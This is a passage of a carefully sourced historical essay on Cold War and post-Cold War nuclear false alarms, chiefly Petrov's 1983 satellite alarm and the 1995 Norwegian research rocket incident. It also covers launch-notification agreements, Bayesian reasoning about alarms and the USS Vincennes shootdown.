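According to Podvig, the computers automatically sent the alarm to the early-warning army, and it appears to have passed through the whole chain to the General Staff. Petrov's assessment was then sent the same way. Podvig adds that alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, so its officers would have had experience with alarms that turned out to be false.

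*Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on GlobalSecurity.org, contradicts part of this. According to the list, which gives no source for this entry, the satellites sent launch data to the warning system's command post, but no false warning went out to the command points that the system was meant to notify. The two accounts may use the word "warning" differently. Officers at the General Staff could have seen an unconfirmed alarm from the satellites without receiving a formal warning from the whole system, which also included the radars. This would also fit the calls to Petrov that Forden and colleagues inferred, because nobody would have called him about an alarm that had not left his building.

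Podvig's version is better supported, but it is still a reconstruction from memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. He says there is virtually no documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents. He writes that the alarm "appears" to have reached the General Staff, and no published log from that night shows whether it did.

### What Petrov's report could change

If the alarm had already gone up the chain, Petrov decided only what his superiors would hear next, not whether the leadership would hear of the alarm. Podvig argues that his superiors would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov, and has found no evidence that the General Staff was preparing to act on it. In his account, its officers could at most have initiated a preliminary command, which makes a launch possible but does not order one.

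In *EKS*, a history of Russia's warning satellites, Hendrickx reaches a similar conclusion for a simpler reason. The radars would not have confirmed the attack, so someone higher up could well have called off the alarm. For five ICBMs from Montana, the lack of radar confirmation would have been clear about a quarter of an hour after the supposed launch. Officers willing to wait that long could have recognized the false alarm even if Petrov had not.

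Petrov may deserve more credit. In an earlier article, Podvig (1994) wrote that the Soviet Union could not strictly follow the rule of confirming an attack with both satellites and radars, because it had never finished its radar network. He concluded that this made the satellites even more important. If Soviet commanders shared that view, a satellite alarm would have carried more weight with them than Podvig's later paper suggests.

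Petrov's position also mattered because he and his crew could see the satellite images, while the computer's message to higher headquarters contained only its own assessment. If the officers above him could not see the images, his report was their first evidence from a person who had looked. A mistaken confirmation would have done more harm than silence, because to hold back, the officers would then have had to go against the advice of the person best placed to know, a specialist in the system's software who had checked the alarm and believed it.

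Petrov's report therefore probably shortened the alarm and removed a reason for the General Staff to prepare its forces. The claim that he prevented a war also assumes that everyone above him would have accepted a report of five missiles and acted on it before radar could confirm or refute it. Nobody has produced evidence for that. Russia Matters quotes Petrov himself as saying in 2004 that "Foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism".

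### The inquiry

The Soviet military took the alarm more seriously than most and set up a high-level commission that reported to the defence minister. A semi-official Russian history records a stern conversation between the minister and the system's chief designer, but dates the episode to July 1983, possibly by mistake. The Sun Journal reports that investigators found many other faults in Oko and blamed technicians in Moldova who had assembled its computers. The authorities then moved assembly work to Ukraine. Poor assembly would not explain why the software mistook sunlight for a missile, so the technicians probably caused some of the other faults but not the alarm.

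The investigators also questioned Petrov's conduct. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm, although he had been holding the telephone in one hand and the intercom in the other. A log written at the time might have settled the disputes about who called whom and when.

Forden and colleagues report that Petrov believed the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat, because blaming an officer was easier than admitting that the Soviet Union had rushed a faulty system into service. He was less bitter in the 2004 interview. He received no further promotion, but he denied that his superiors had persecuted him and said he had continued to command shifts. He left the military in 1984 for a technical division that worked on satellites, and retired in 1993 to look after his sick wife.

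### A second viewing angle

Engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out rare reflections. It helped that Soviet satellites sent nearly all their data to the ground. American satellites discarded most of the background before anyone could study it, while Soviet engineers could build up a record of how clouds, sunlight and snow looked at different hours and seasons. Forden and colleagues thought that such a record could lead to more sensitive satellites with fewer false alarms. It could not have helped much in September 1983, because the Soviet satellites had begun watching the operational American missile fields only in 1981 and had passed through few equinoxes.

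The Soviet Union also added a satellite in a different position. Cosmos 1546, launched on 29 March 1984, reached a geostationary position over the Atlantic at 24 degrees west in May. It was an Oko satellite of the same type as the others and also viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle, but from the east, while the satellites in elliptical orbits viewed them from the north. Clouds can reflect sunlight towards a satellite in this way only when the sun is on the opposite side from it. For Cosmos 1546, this happened when the sun was low in the west, towards evening in Montana, rather than in the early afternoon, as in the September alarm. At any given moment, at least one of the two views should have been free of reflections.

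Forden and colleagues treated the new satellite as support for their explanation of the alarm, and the timing fits, but the Soviet Union had planned the satellite before the alarm. Podvig found that it had registered the position in 1981 with the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates satellite frequencies, and had declared that operations there would begin in 1982. The alarm may have made the delayed project more urgent, but it cannot have been the original reason for the project. A geostationary satellite also had an obvious use unrelated to sunlight, since it could watch the missile fields all day and fill gaps when other satellites failed.

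The second angle did not satisfy dual phenomenology, because both satellites detected infrared light. The same programming error in the processing of both sets of data could still have produced matching false launch reports. But a different angle can be almost as useful as a different kind of sensor for identifying false alarms caused by reflected sunlight, because that error depends on where the satellite is.

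From 1984 the Soviet Union and later Russia kept at least one satellite at that position almost all the time until the late 1990s. In 1991 the Soviet Union launched the first of a new generation that could reportedly detect missiles against the Earth's surface, although Hendrickx notes that many of these satellites failed early. Russia began launching their replacements, the EKS satellites, in 2015. *Early warning*, a page that tracks the Russian system, reported that four of them might be working in January 2026. According to the page, the full system is expected to have ten satellites, some of them in geosynchronous orbit, so it will also combine different viewing angles.

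## Why did a Norwegian research rocket alarm Russia in January 1995?

On 25 January 1995 a Russian early-warning radar detected a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. The radar crew did not know this, and for some minutes Russian officers treated it as a possible American missile. Nearly all accounts agree on these events, but they differ on how far up the chain of command the alarm went and whether President Boris Yeltsin dealt with it while the rocket was still in the air.

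### A larger rocket than usual

The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was 21 metres long and weighed about six tons. It took off from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, at 06:24 Greenwich time, or 9:24 in Moscow, according to *How Boris saved the Kremlin* (Higgins, 1995). Norway had launched more than 600 research rockets since 1962, but Podvig notes that this one was significantly larger than any earlier rocket from the site.

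Postol (2022), in *A Route to Armageddon*, reproduces the flight plan. The rocket was to climb so steeply that it would be 156 km up but only 60 km from the launch site when its last motor stopped. It would then coast to a peak of 1,383 km and fall into the Arctic Ocean about 1,830 km from the launch site, about 22 minutes after launch. It actually reached 1,453 km, according to EUCOM, the US military's European command.

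The radar that detected the rocket was near Olenegorsk on the Kola Peninsula, roughly 730 km east of Andøya. At that distance, the curve of the Earth hides anything below about 42 km (the distance squared, divided by twice the Earth's radius). A radar beam that starts a few degrees above the horizon misses even more. The crew therefore probably first detected the rocket a minute or slightly more after launch, when its first three motors had already burned out.

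The rest of the rocket's flight happened to resemble the middle of a flight by a Trident, the American navy's main submarine-launched ballistic missile. Forden and colleagues compared the two step by step. The times, heights and speeds below come from the flight plan.

| Seconds after launch | Height | Speed | Event | What it resembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 58 km | 2.5 km/s | Third stage burns out | Hidden below the radar's horizon |
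| 65 | 79 km | 2.4 km/s | Nose cone comes off | A Trident shedding its nose cone |
| 70 | 90 km | 2.3 km/s | Third stage separates and trails behind | A Trident's discarded first stage |
| 74 to 93 | 99 to 156 km | 2.3 to 4.7 km/s | Fourth stage burns | A Trident's second stage |

The radar's resolution was too low to show the object's shape, so the crew could judge it only by its height, speed and the pieces it shed. Forden and colleagues thought it nearly certain that engineers had programmed the radar's computers to raise an alarm at this sequence. Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the Russian radar forces, later said that civilian and nuclear missiles "look practically the same" early in flight.

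The resemblance also made it harder to judge where the rocket would land. Once a rocket's last motor stops, only gravity and a little air resistance act on it, so a radar can calculate the landing place from its position and velocity. For the Black Brant, this was possible from the 93rd second. But a Trident has three stages, so a crew who believed they had just watched the second burn out would have expected a third to fire, which could have moved the landing place by thousands of kilometres. They could rule this out only by waiting to see whether the object sped up again.

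Sokolov also said that on a more efficient path the rocket could have flown 3,500 km, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is actually only about 1,850 km from Andøya, almost exactly as far as the rocket was due to fly in the other direction. The shorter distance makes the crew's concern more reasonable, because an object with the rocket's speed could have reached the capital if it had been heading there.

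### Why a single missile could matter

The radar had found only one rocket, heading north, away from Russia, and Forden and colleagues explain why this was not enough to dismiss the alarm. The rocket's path crossed the route American ICBMs would take from their main fields to Moscow. A Trident on that path could have carried warheads meant to explode high above the Arctic and blind the Russian radars before a larger attack. Petrov's reasoning in 1983, that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, therefore did not rule out an attack in 1995.

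Such an explosion blinds a radar without damaging it. X-rays from the bomb knock electrons loose from air molecules at heights of 60 to 80 km, and the free electrons absorb passing radio waves. Postol gives the example of Starfish, an American test in July 1962 that exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 km above the Pacific. He estimates that such an explosion would prevent a radar from searching the sky behind it for tens of minutes.

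Russian radars were especially vulnerable because they used low frequencies, which free electrons absorb more. Their designers had chosen these frequencies because warheads reflect them strongly. The absorption loss in decibels falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a radar at 150 megahertz, near the frequency of the older Soviet sets, would lose about eight times as many decibels as one at 430 megahertz, near that of the American Pave Paws.

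An attacker would blind the radars only to hide something else, so the Russian officers next had to determine whether other missiles were on their way. The warning satellites showed no ICBM launches, but they did not cover the oceans well enough to rule out launches from submarines. Submarines were the more plausible threat, because a blinding explosion would have warned Moscow long before most ICBMs could arrive. Tridents from the Atlantic could have destroyed the city less than ten minutes after a radar first detected them. Forden and colleagues suggest that this gap in coverage explains why the Russians reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its peak, before they ended the alert.

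Other fears may have played a part. Western officials later suggested that the Russians had worried about an attack on their command system by electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy from a high-altitude explosion that can damage electronics. The Russians may also have feared a strike on the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula, five or six minutes' flight away. The analyst Bruce Blair explained in an interview for Frontline's *russian roulette* that the launch area was suspicious because American Trident submarines were known to patrol there.

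### The letter from Oslo

Norway had announced the launch five weeks in advance. On 21 December 1994 its foreign ministry wrote to all the embassies in Oslo about an "international scientific rocket campaign" between 15 January and 10 February. There would be three launches, one of a Black Brant XII and two of small weather rockets. Each could take place between 5 a.m. and noon, Norwegian time, on any day in that period. The ministry gave the coordinates of the launcher and the areas where each stage would fall, as a warning to ships, and added that no reply was necessary.

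The ministry did not mention the rocket's size, peak height or likely appearance on radar, or that Andøya had never launched anything so large. Readers of its letter had to work this out from the rocket's name, the words "four stage configuration", or where the last stage would fall, less than 500 km from the North Pole. The letter also gave no exact launch time, because the scientists had to wait for suitable conditions. The 22-minute flight could begin at any moment within a window of seven hours a day for 27 days, a total of 189 hours.

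Norway then put a more precise notice on the international air traffic control network, and on the day of the launch it broadcast the time and place on radio channels used by ships. A Russian scientist was also visiting the range that day. But the notices were for pilots and sailors, and a radar crew on the Kola Peninsula would have learned of them only if somebody had passed them on.

The usual explanation is that Norway's letter announcing the launch got lost in the Russian bureaucracy. This comes from a *Washington Post* report by David Hoffman, which Senator Roberts (1998), in *NATO Expansion*, had printed in the Congressional Record. Hoffman wrote that earlier notices had reached the radar crews but this one had not. Roberts's own version, that the letter "got lost in the mail", is less likely, since the Norwegian ministry had addressed it to embassies in Oslo, and a Norwegian diplomat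 in Moscow said the day after the launch that the Russians had been notified. Chatham House's case study includes a version that blames an error at the Russian foreign ministry, but concludes that nobody knows whether the information reached the relevant authorities.

Alternatively, the letter may have arrived and nobody saw anything unusual in it. After more than 600 harmless launches, an official had little reason to study the impact coordinates of another. A crew who had received the notice might then have expected a small rocket and not connected it with what appeared on their screen.

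Sokolov's statement that "We were not informed" supports the first explanation, although he had an interest in shifting blame from his own forces. Podvig also thinks the radar operators, and perhaps the warning system's command centre, most likely never received the notice, and adds that the rocket's size may have contributed to the alarm. The two explanations could both be true, since an official who thought the letter routine would have been more likely to file it than to send it to the military.

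### From Olenegorsk to Moscow

The most detailed account of the alarm's route comes from Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of the Cheget, the briefcase that links the Russian president to the nuclear command system. In Hoffman's report, Devyanin says the radar operators feared that their superiors would reprimand them for a false alarm. But they also feared a repeat of 1987, when Mathias Rust, a young German, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed by Red Square. They decided to report an unidentified missile with an unknown destination.

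A general on duty received the report on a terminal called Krokus. He too preferred to pass it on rather than take the blame for a disaster. Devyanin said the alert then travelled over Kavkaz, the communications network that connects the country's leaders in an emergency. It set off signals on three briefcases belonging to Yeltsin, Defence Minister Pavel Grachev and Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff.

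Nobody has published a log with times for these steps. The following reconstruction combines the flight plan with the later accounts.

| Minutes after launch | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | The Olenegorsk radar detects the rocket | Estimated from the distance and the flight plan |
| 1.5 | The last motor stops, which fixes the landing place | Flight plan |
| About 6 | Officers establish that the rocket will land outside Russia | Popular account, no source given |
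| About 9 | Yeltsin learns that an attack is unlikely | Popular account, no source given |
| 11 to 12 | The rocket nears its peak and the Russians end the alert | Forden and colleagues, with the flight plan |
| 22 | The rocket falls into the sea | Flight plan |

The entries for minutes 6 and 9 have the weakest sourcing. They come from a post on RallyPoint, a website for American service members, which puts the two events five and eight minutes after detection. This timing agrees with Blair's estimate that confusion lasted several minutes, perhaps as many as eight, but the post and the estimate may rely on the same earlier reports. An officer at the warning station gave a calmer account to the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1997. He said that the track pointed towards Spitsbergen, far to the north, and that the crew did not need to take any extraordinary action. A 2020 Russian newspaper article put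 the length of the crisis at about half an hour, which is longer than the rocket was in the air.

Accounts also differ on how the nuclear forces responded. Blair said some orders to raise combat readiness went out, but none to disperse mobile missiles or load warheads onto bombers. The former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress in 1996 that Russia had gone on "some sort of" alert, though not a full one. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the alert had reportedly not reached the launch crews. Blair and Sokov may both be right, since the warning could have reached the crews' headquarters but not the crews themselves.

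### Did Yeltsin use the Cheget?

The outside world first heard of the launch on the afternoon of 25 January, when the Russian news agency Interfax, citing a military source, falsely reported that Russian defences had shot down a rocket from northern Europe. Russia had no missile defences in the region that could have done this. The dollar rose on the currency markets, and a Norwegian bank telephoned the director of the Andøya range to ask whether he was responsible. Interfax withdrew the story within about an hour.

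Officials were describing the affair as a misunderstanding by the next morning, but Yeltsin then revived it. According to The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile*, he told Interfax at the start of a trip to Lipetsk that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time and had followed the rocket with his generals "from beginning to end". The newspaper added that it was not clear whether he meant the nuclear briefcase or another communications device.

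Peter Pry, a former CIA official, centred his book *War Scare* (1999) on this episode. He called the alarm "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", because no leader of a nuclear power had ever opened a nuclear briefcase in response to a perceived threat. In an interview for Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), Podvig rated the danger 3 out of 10. He thought it highly unlikely that the alarm had reached Yeltsin that day, and plausible that officials had staged a scene with the briefcase for him the next day.

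| Person | Account of the briefcase | How he could know |
|---|---|---|
| Yeltsin | He used it during the flight | He would have been present |
| Devyanin | The alert reached all three briefcases | He designed the system |
| Sokov | The alert reached Yeltsin's briefcase and ended within minutes | Not stated; he had left the foreign ministry in 1992 |
| Blair | The General Staff activated it and held an emergency conference | Research on Russian nuclear command |
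| Podvig | Probably not activated that day | Interviews with people who knew the system, and a message from Blair |

Yeltsin is the only person in the table who claimed to have taken part, but his account has serious faults. He said that the rocket was "not so big" and that Norway had not expected Russia to detect it. It was the largest ever launched from Andøya, and the range director said it carried so many transmitters that anyone looking at the sky could have found it. Yeltsin cannot have followed it from the beginning, because the radar needed about a minute to detect it and the report then had to pass through several people. He also boasted that the military had known within a minute where it would come down. If that were true, an emergency conference would have been unnecessary by the time anyone could have arranged one.

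Devyanin's account is more precise, but he may have been describing how the system was supposed to work rather than what happened that day. A designer knows how the terminals and networks are connected, and could describe an alarm's route without knowing how far this one travelled. Hoffman did not say whether Devyanin had seen records from that day or spoken to anyone on duty.

Podvig's position has changed over time. In 2000 he and two co-authors wrote that Yeltsin had been directly involved in assessing the warning. In *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (2005), Podvig wrote that the alarm had apparently reached the top of the command structure before officers identified the rocket as harmless. CISAC's *If It's Broke, Don't Fix It*, an article from the same period, also describes the alarm reaching Yeltsin, but only after officers had identified the rocket as harmless. By 2025 Podvig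 had concluded that no knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter had confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases on 25 January. He drew partly on a twentieth-anniversary workshop with Norwegian, American and Russian participants in the event. The workshop's organiser, Pelopidas, still treats the alarm as a near use of nuclear weapons in *The closest we came to nuclear war*.

Podvig's source for the demonstration on the following day is a message that Blair sent him in January 2014. But Blair had earlier told Frontline that the General Staff activated the briefcase during the alarm. He may have changed his mind or only passed on what somebody else had told him. Yeltsin made his claim to Interfax in Lipetsk on the day of the supposed demonstration, so the demonstration can explain the claim only if it took place earlier that day.

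Yeltsin had an obvious motive to exaggerate. Russian troops were fighting a badly prepared war in Chechnya, and he told journalists that the army had shown it was not weak. Kolesnikov made almost the same boast, and addressed it to foreign observers who had written about the decline of Russian forces in Chechnya. A reporter for *Kommersant* suggested at the time that Yeltsin might have mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's nuclear weapons. *Izvestia* later reported a rivalry within the military. The forces that ran the warning system faced a proposal to place them under the missile forces, and the alarm let them show Yeltsin how useful they were.

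These motives explain why Yeltsin and his generals publicised the alarm, but they are weak evidence about what happened, because Yeltsin would have had the same reasons to boast whether or not he had really used the briefcase. Others who disagreed about how serious the alarm was had interests too. Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed a Russian military research institute, was defending his country's command system when he said he saw no danger in the alarm, "none at all". Blair was warning that both countries kept their missiles too ready to launch, and a serious alarm supported his case.

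The evidence therefore supports an alarm at Olenegorsk that reached at least one command centre in Moscow. The only evidence for the briefcase's involvement is Yeltsin's unreliable statement and several accounts by people who are not known to have been there. Pry's ranking depends on the briefcase, because he based it on the president having to make an immediate decision. Podvig's low rating depends less on it. He argues that even if Yeltsin had opened the briefcase, he could at most have issued the preliminary command, since Russian procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory before launching.

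### Launch notices and shared data

The easiest remedy was to give better notice of launches. According to Podvig, Norway changed its notification procedures after the alarm. If a notice includes the time, place and direction of a launch, a radar crew can check the track on their screens against it instead of relying on trust, and they have reason for concern only if the two differ.

The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in the two capitals for exchanging urgent messages. A 1988 agreement requires each to give the other at least 24 hours' notice of any ICBM or SLBM test. Chatham House points out that the agreement did not cover scientific rockets and that Norway was not a party to it. When Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, in February 2023, it said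 it would continue to exchange the 1988 notices. New START expired in February 2026, but the 1988 agreement is separate and did not expire with it.

The Hague Code of Conduct extended launch notices to many more countries. States began subscribing to it in November 2002, and more than 140 have now joined, including Russia, the United States and Norway, but not China. They promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles, giving the type of rocket, the launch area, the planned period and the direction. The code is a political commitment with no inspections or penalties. It does not clearly require notice of research rockets like the one launched in 1995, which are not weapons and do not put anything into orbit, though Norway can announce such launches voluntarily.

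In September 1998 Yeltsin and President Clinton announced a more ambitious plan, under which their countries would share warning data. American and Russian officers tried a version of this over the New Year of 2000, when both governments feared that computers might fail at the change of date. The Arms Control Association's *Cooperating With Russia on Missile Defense* dates the formal agreement on a Joint Data Exchange Center to June 2000. In early descriptions of the plan, officers from both countries would sit in one room in Moscow, each with displays from their own warning system, and could see each other's screens. The planners chose an old schoolhouse nearly an hour from central Moscow. The exchange centre never opened, and in 2026 the two countries still have no equivalent.

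Critics doubted that the centre would have worked. A paper for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, called it "inherently ineffective" because Russia might not believe American data. The objection is strongest for a surprise attack, the case that matters most, because the attacker would be unlikely to report the launch to its victim. According to PBS, even American defence officials admitted that in 1995 the centre would only have made it easier to pass on the launch notice. But the failure to pass on that notice is the most likely cause of the alarm. An officer in Moscow with the Norwegian letter and a direct line to the radar crews could have ended the alarm in a minute or two, provided the crews believed the letter.

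Forden and colleagues also listed ways to improve Russia's own ability to detect missiles. The United States could have paid about $200 million to launch seven warning satellites that Russia had built but not launched. These would have watched only the American ICBM fields, which the existing satellites already covered in 1995. To check for Tridents, Russia needed things far more expensive than a letter, either satellites that could watch the oceans or new radars facing the gaps in its network.

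## What let people recognise the alarms as false?

In most cases, officers recognised the false alarms because other evidence contradicted them and nothing else suggested war was about to start. Individual judgement mattered most in September 1983, when no independent sensor could yet have detected the reported missiles.

| Alarm | Independent sensors | What looked implausible | Context and earlier distrust | Time available |
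|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Little, since the data simulated a mass attack | No acute crisis with Moscow | 15 minutes or less for the SLBMs |
| June 1980 | Satellites and Pave Paws detected nothing | Totals jumped and differed between posts | False numbers on 28 May and a false attack seven months earlier | 15 minutes or less for the SLBMs |
| September 1983 | None could have detected the missiles in the first minutes | Only five missiles | Very tense relations, but a new and unreliable satellite system | About 12 minutes for Soviet leaders, by Petrov's estimate |
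| January 1995 | Satellites detected no ICBMs but could not rule out SLBMs | One missile, heading away from Russia | Good relations with the West | Under 10 minutes if Tridents had followed |

The American officers had the easiest task, because two kinds of working sensor contradicted their screens. Even so, on 3 June 1980 NORAD did not give its formal verdict until about 28 minutes after the first two SLBMs appeared on SAC's display. Real missiles might have landed 13 minutes before that, so the lack of explosions had already shown that those two were false.

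Leaders would have had less time to decide than the missiles took to fly, because detecting an attack, conferring and sending orders all take minutes. In *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used earlier estimates of the time left for an informed decision to fire on sensor evidence alone. The best guesses for the United States were about 20 minutes against ICBMs and three minutes against SLBMs. For Russia, they were 16 minutes against ICBMs and effectively none against SLBMs.

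### The odds after an alarm

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the odds that an alarm is real:

Odds of attack after the alarm = odds before it × (chance of the alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of the alarm if there is none)

Suppose the odds of an attack on a given night are 1 in 100,000. The warning system would certainly report a real attack, but it also gives a serious false alarm on one night in 200. An alarm is then 200 times as likely on a night with an attack as on a night without one, which raises the odds of a real attack to about 1 in 500.

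Now suppose that a second, independent sensor detects nothing. It would miss a real attack 1 per cent of the time, and it almost always detects nothing on a night without an attack. This result is therefore about a hundredth as likely with an attack as without one, so the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 50,000.

The false-alarm rate in this example is close to the American record. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, counted six false alarms at NORAD from 1978 to 1980, or about one every 180 nights. The starting odds are much harder to estimate. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats such a probability as a degree of belief and warns that there may be little evidence to base it on. But whatever the starting odds, the alarm multiplies them by 200 and the second sensor divides them by 100.

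The same evidence supports a different conclusion in a crisis. The table shows the same calculation for a night when the chance of an attack is 1 in 100. In the last row, the second sensor has stopped sending data instead of working normally. The assumptions for that row are that an attacker would disable the sensor in half of all attacks, and that ordinary faults put it out of service on one night in 100.

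| Evidence | Calm night | Night in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Alarm alone | About 1 in 500 | 67% |
| Alarm, and a working second sensor detects nothing | About 1 in 50,000 | 2% |
| Alarm, and the second sensor is out of service | About 1 in 11 | 99% |

The second sensor changes the odds that the alarm is real by a factor of 100, and the difference between a calm night and a crisis changes them by about 1,000. Neither depends on who is on duty. On a calm night, an officer with no special insight who calculated the odds would have doubted the alarm before checking anything else. Much of the credit that popular accounts give to individual officers therefore belongs to the engineers who provided separate sensors and to the absence of a crisis.

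Officers still need judgement to decide how much weight to give a sensor's reading. If a sensor could not yet have detected a missile, the lack of a detection does not change the odds of an attack. Soviet radars could not yet have detected missiles early in the 1983 alarm, so Petrov had to rely on weaker evidence, such as the number of missiles reported. He deserves more personal credit than the Americans, who could check a direct satellite feed.

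According to Chatham House, Petrov checked readings from other Oko satellites and found that they matched the first warning. If this is right, the match was weak evidence that the warning was real, because the satellites used the same kind of sensor and software. Chatham House's account also fits poorly with the explanation by Forden and colleagues, in which the sunlight reached one satellite in a particular position.

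Distrust of the equipment also makes people less likely to believe a false alarm, because an alarm is weaker evidence of an attack when false ones are common. Podvig lists the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems among the factors that reduced the danger, since operators tended to interpret ambiguous signals as malfunctions.

However, when better engineering makes false alarms rarer, officers have more reason to believe the ones that still occur. If a system gives a serious false alarm only once in ten years, the chance that an alarm on a calm night signals a real attack is about 1 in 28, compared with 1 in 500 in the first example.

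### What a crisis would have changed

NORAD's procedures took political tension into account, but more crudely than Bayes' rule does. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's account, in which NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning information about whether an attack was likely. Positive signs from any two were enough for NORAD to conclude with high confidence that an attack was under way. Blair warned that a false alarm from one sensor during a crisis could therefore have convinced NORAD that an attack was real.

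In the example, a crisis and an alarm together give a 67 per cent chance of attack, which is too low to justify high confidence. The chance falls to 2 per cent if the other sensor is working and detects nothing. An officer who applied the rule literally would still have counted two positive signs, the crisis and the alarm.

Blair also found that in a crisis NORAD would have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a positive sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. The bottom row of the table shows this reasoning. An enemy has good reason to disable a sensor, so a failure during a crisis is real evidence of attack. But equipment also fails by itself, so officers need to estimate how often this happens. If they underestimate the rate, they will give the failure too much weight.

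Russian practice may have changed in a similar way. Barrett and colleagues cite a description of Russian procedures in which satellite data could matter less once forces were on high alert. Commanders could issue a missile attack signal on radar data alone, although they might apply stricter criteria and track the missiles for longer. If so, the requirement for two kinds of sensor was weakest in both countries when a false alarm would have seemed most believable.

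Officers did not face these conditions in any of the four alarms. The 1983 alarm came closest, but Podvig argues that Petrov could still judge that a massive American first strike was not credible. Soviet planners expected nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, and in September 1983 there was neither, although relations were hostile.

### When people misread good data

A correct sensor reading helps only if people understand it and pass it on accurately. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

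| | Crew's reports | Aegis recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Iranian F-14 fighter | Only the transponder code that the airport had assigned to the airliner |
| Altitude near the time of firing | 7,800 feet, descending | About 12,900 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Route | Leaving its route to attack | Inside its assigned air corridor |

The crew had strong reasons to expect an attack. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around 4 July. An Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship, USS Stark, by mistake the year before.

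One operator briefly picked up a military identification signal and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. He had left his receiver aimed at the airport instead of moving it with the aircraft, so the signal probably came from a military plane on the ground. The sailor who coordinated tactical information then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own display showed it climbing.

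A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the inquiry suggested that the sailor's behaviour was a case of "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously make the evidence fit what they expect. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed on the false reports without looking at the display in front of him, and the captain's large screens could not show altitude. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this but did not change his assessment.

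One misreading can greatly change an officer's estimate of what an aircraft is. Suppose he thinks it equally likely to be a fighter or an airliner, and believes that at this point a fighter would be descending three times out of four and an airliner one time out of four. If he correctly reads that the aircraft is climbing, the chance that it is a fighter falls to 25 per cent, but if he misreads it as descending, the chance rises to 75 per cent.

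The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He held fire when the aircraft reached the distance at which he had planned to shoot, partly because his crew had not picked up a fighter's radar. But the missing signal could not show whether the aircraft was a fighter, because F-14s could fly with their radars off and none of the three American ships picked up the airliner's weather radar either.

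About 18 miles away, the captain of USS Sides tracked the same aircraft at its true altitude of around 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. His task was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he was not in a gun battle. But his correct assessment shows that the mistake could have been avoided with the available data.

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received. He also concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. The officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have determined Rogers's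 decision, since an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked.

The crew's errors also spread beyond the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first public account, in which Crowe said the airliner was outside its corridor and diving.

Soviet officers had made a comparable mistake less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, when they ordered a fighter to shoot down the Korean airliner. In Chatham House's account, Soviet radar operators had been tracking an American surveillance plane. They lost it when its track crossed the airliner's, and followed the airliner instead. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights on the aircraft, but nobody on the ground treated this as a reason to stop.

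In June 1980 and September 1983, people corrected computers, but on the Vincennes the computer had the right altitude and people passed on a wrong one. In each case, the correct answer came from comparing a claim with independent evidence. The cases do not support a general rule that officers should trust either people or machines.

### Were the doubters typical?

Petrov may have been an unusual officer. According to Chatham House, he was standing in for a sick colleague that night and had spent several weeks removing faults from the main computer. Blair, who met him, believed that Petrov's training had not conditioned him to accept a computer's assessment as final. The computer's top reliability rating added to Petrov's doubts because he knew the system could not achieve it in those conditions. An officer who knew less about the software might have taken the rating as confirmation.

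Other Soviet officers doubted their equipment too. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled the land-based missiles. Podvig reports that only one of about thirty centres obeyed and the others recognised the order as a mistake. The officers were judging an unexpected order, not a report of incoming missiles, and some may have consulted one another. Still, the episode is good evidence that doubt was normal in peacetime.

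A warning system should not depend on one person to doubt a false message, because the chance that someone will accept one grows with the number of messages. If each officer has a 1 in 30 chance of accepting a false message, and 20 such messages each reach a different officer, there is about an even chance that at least one officer will accept one.

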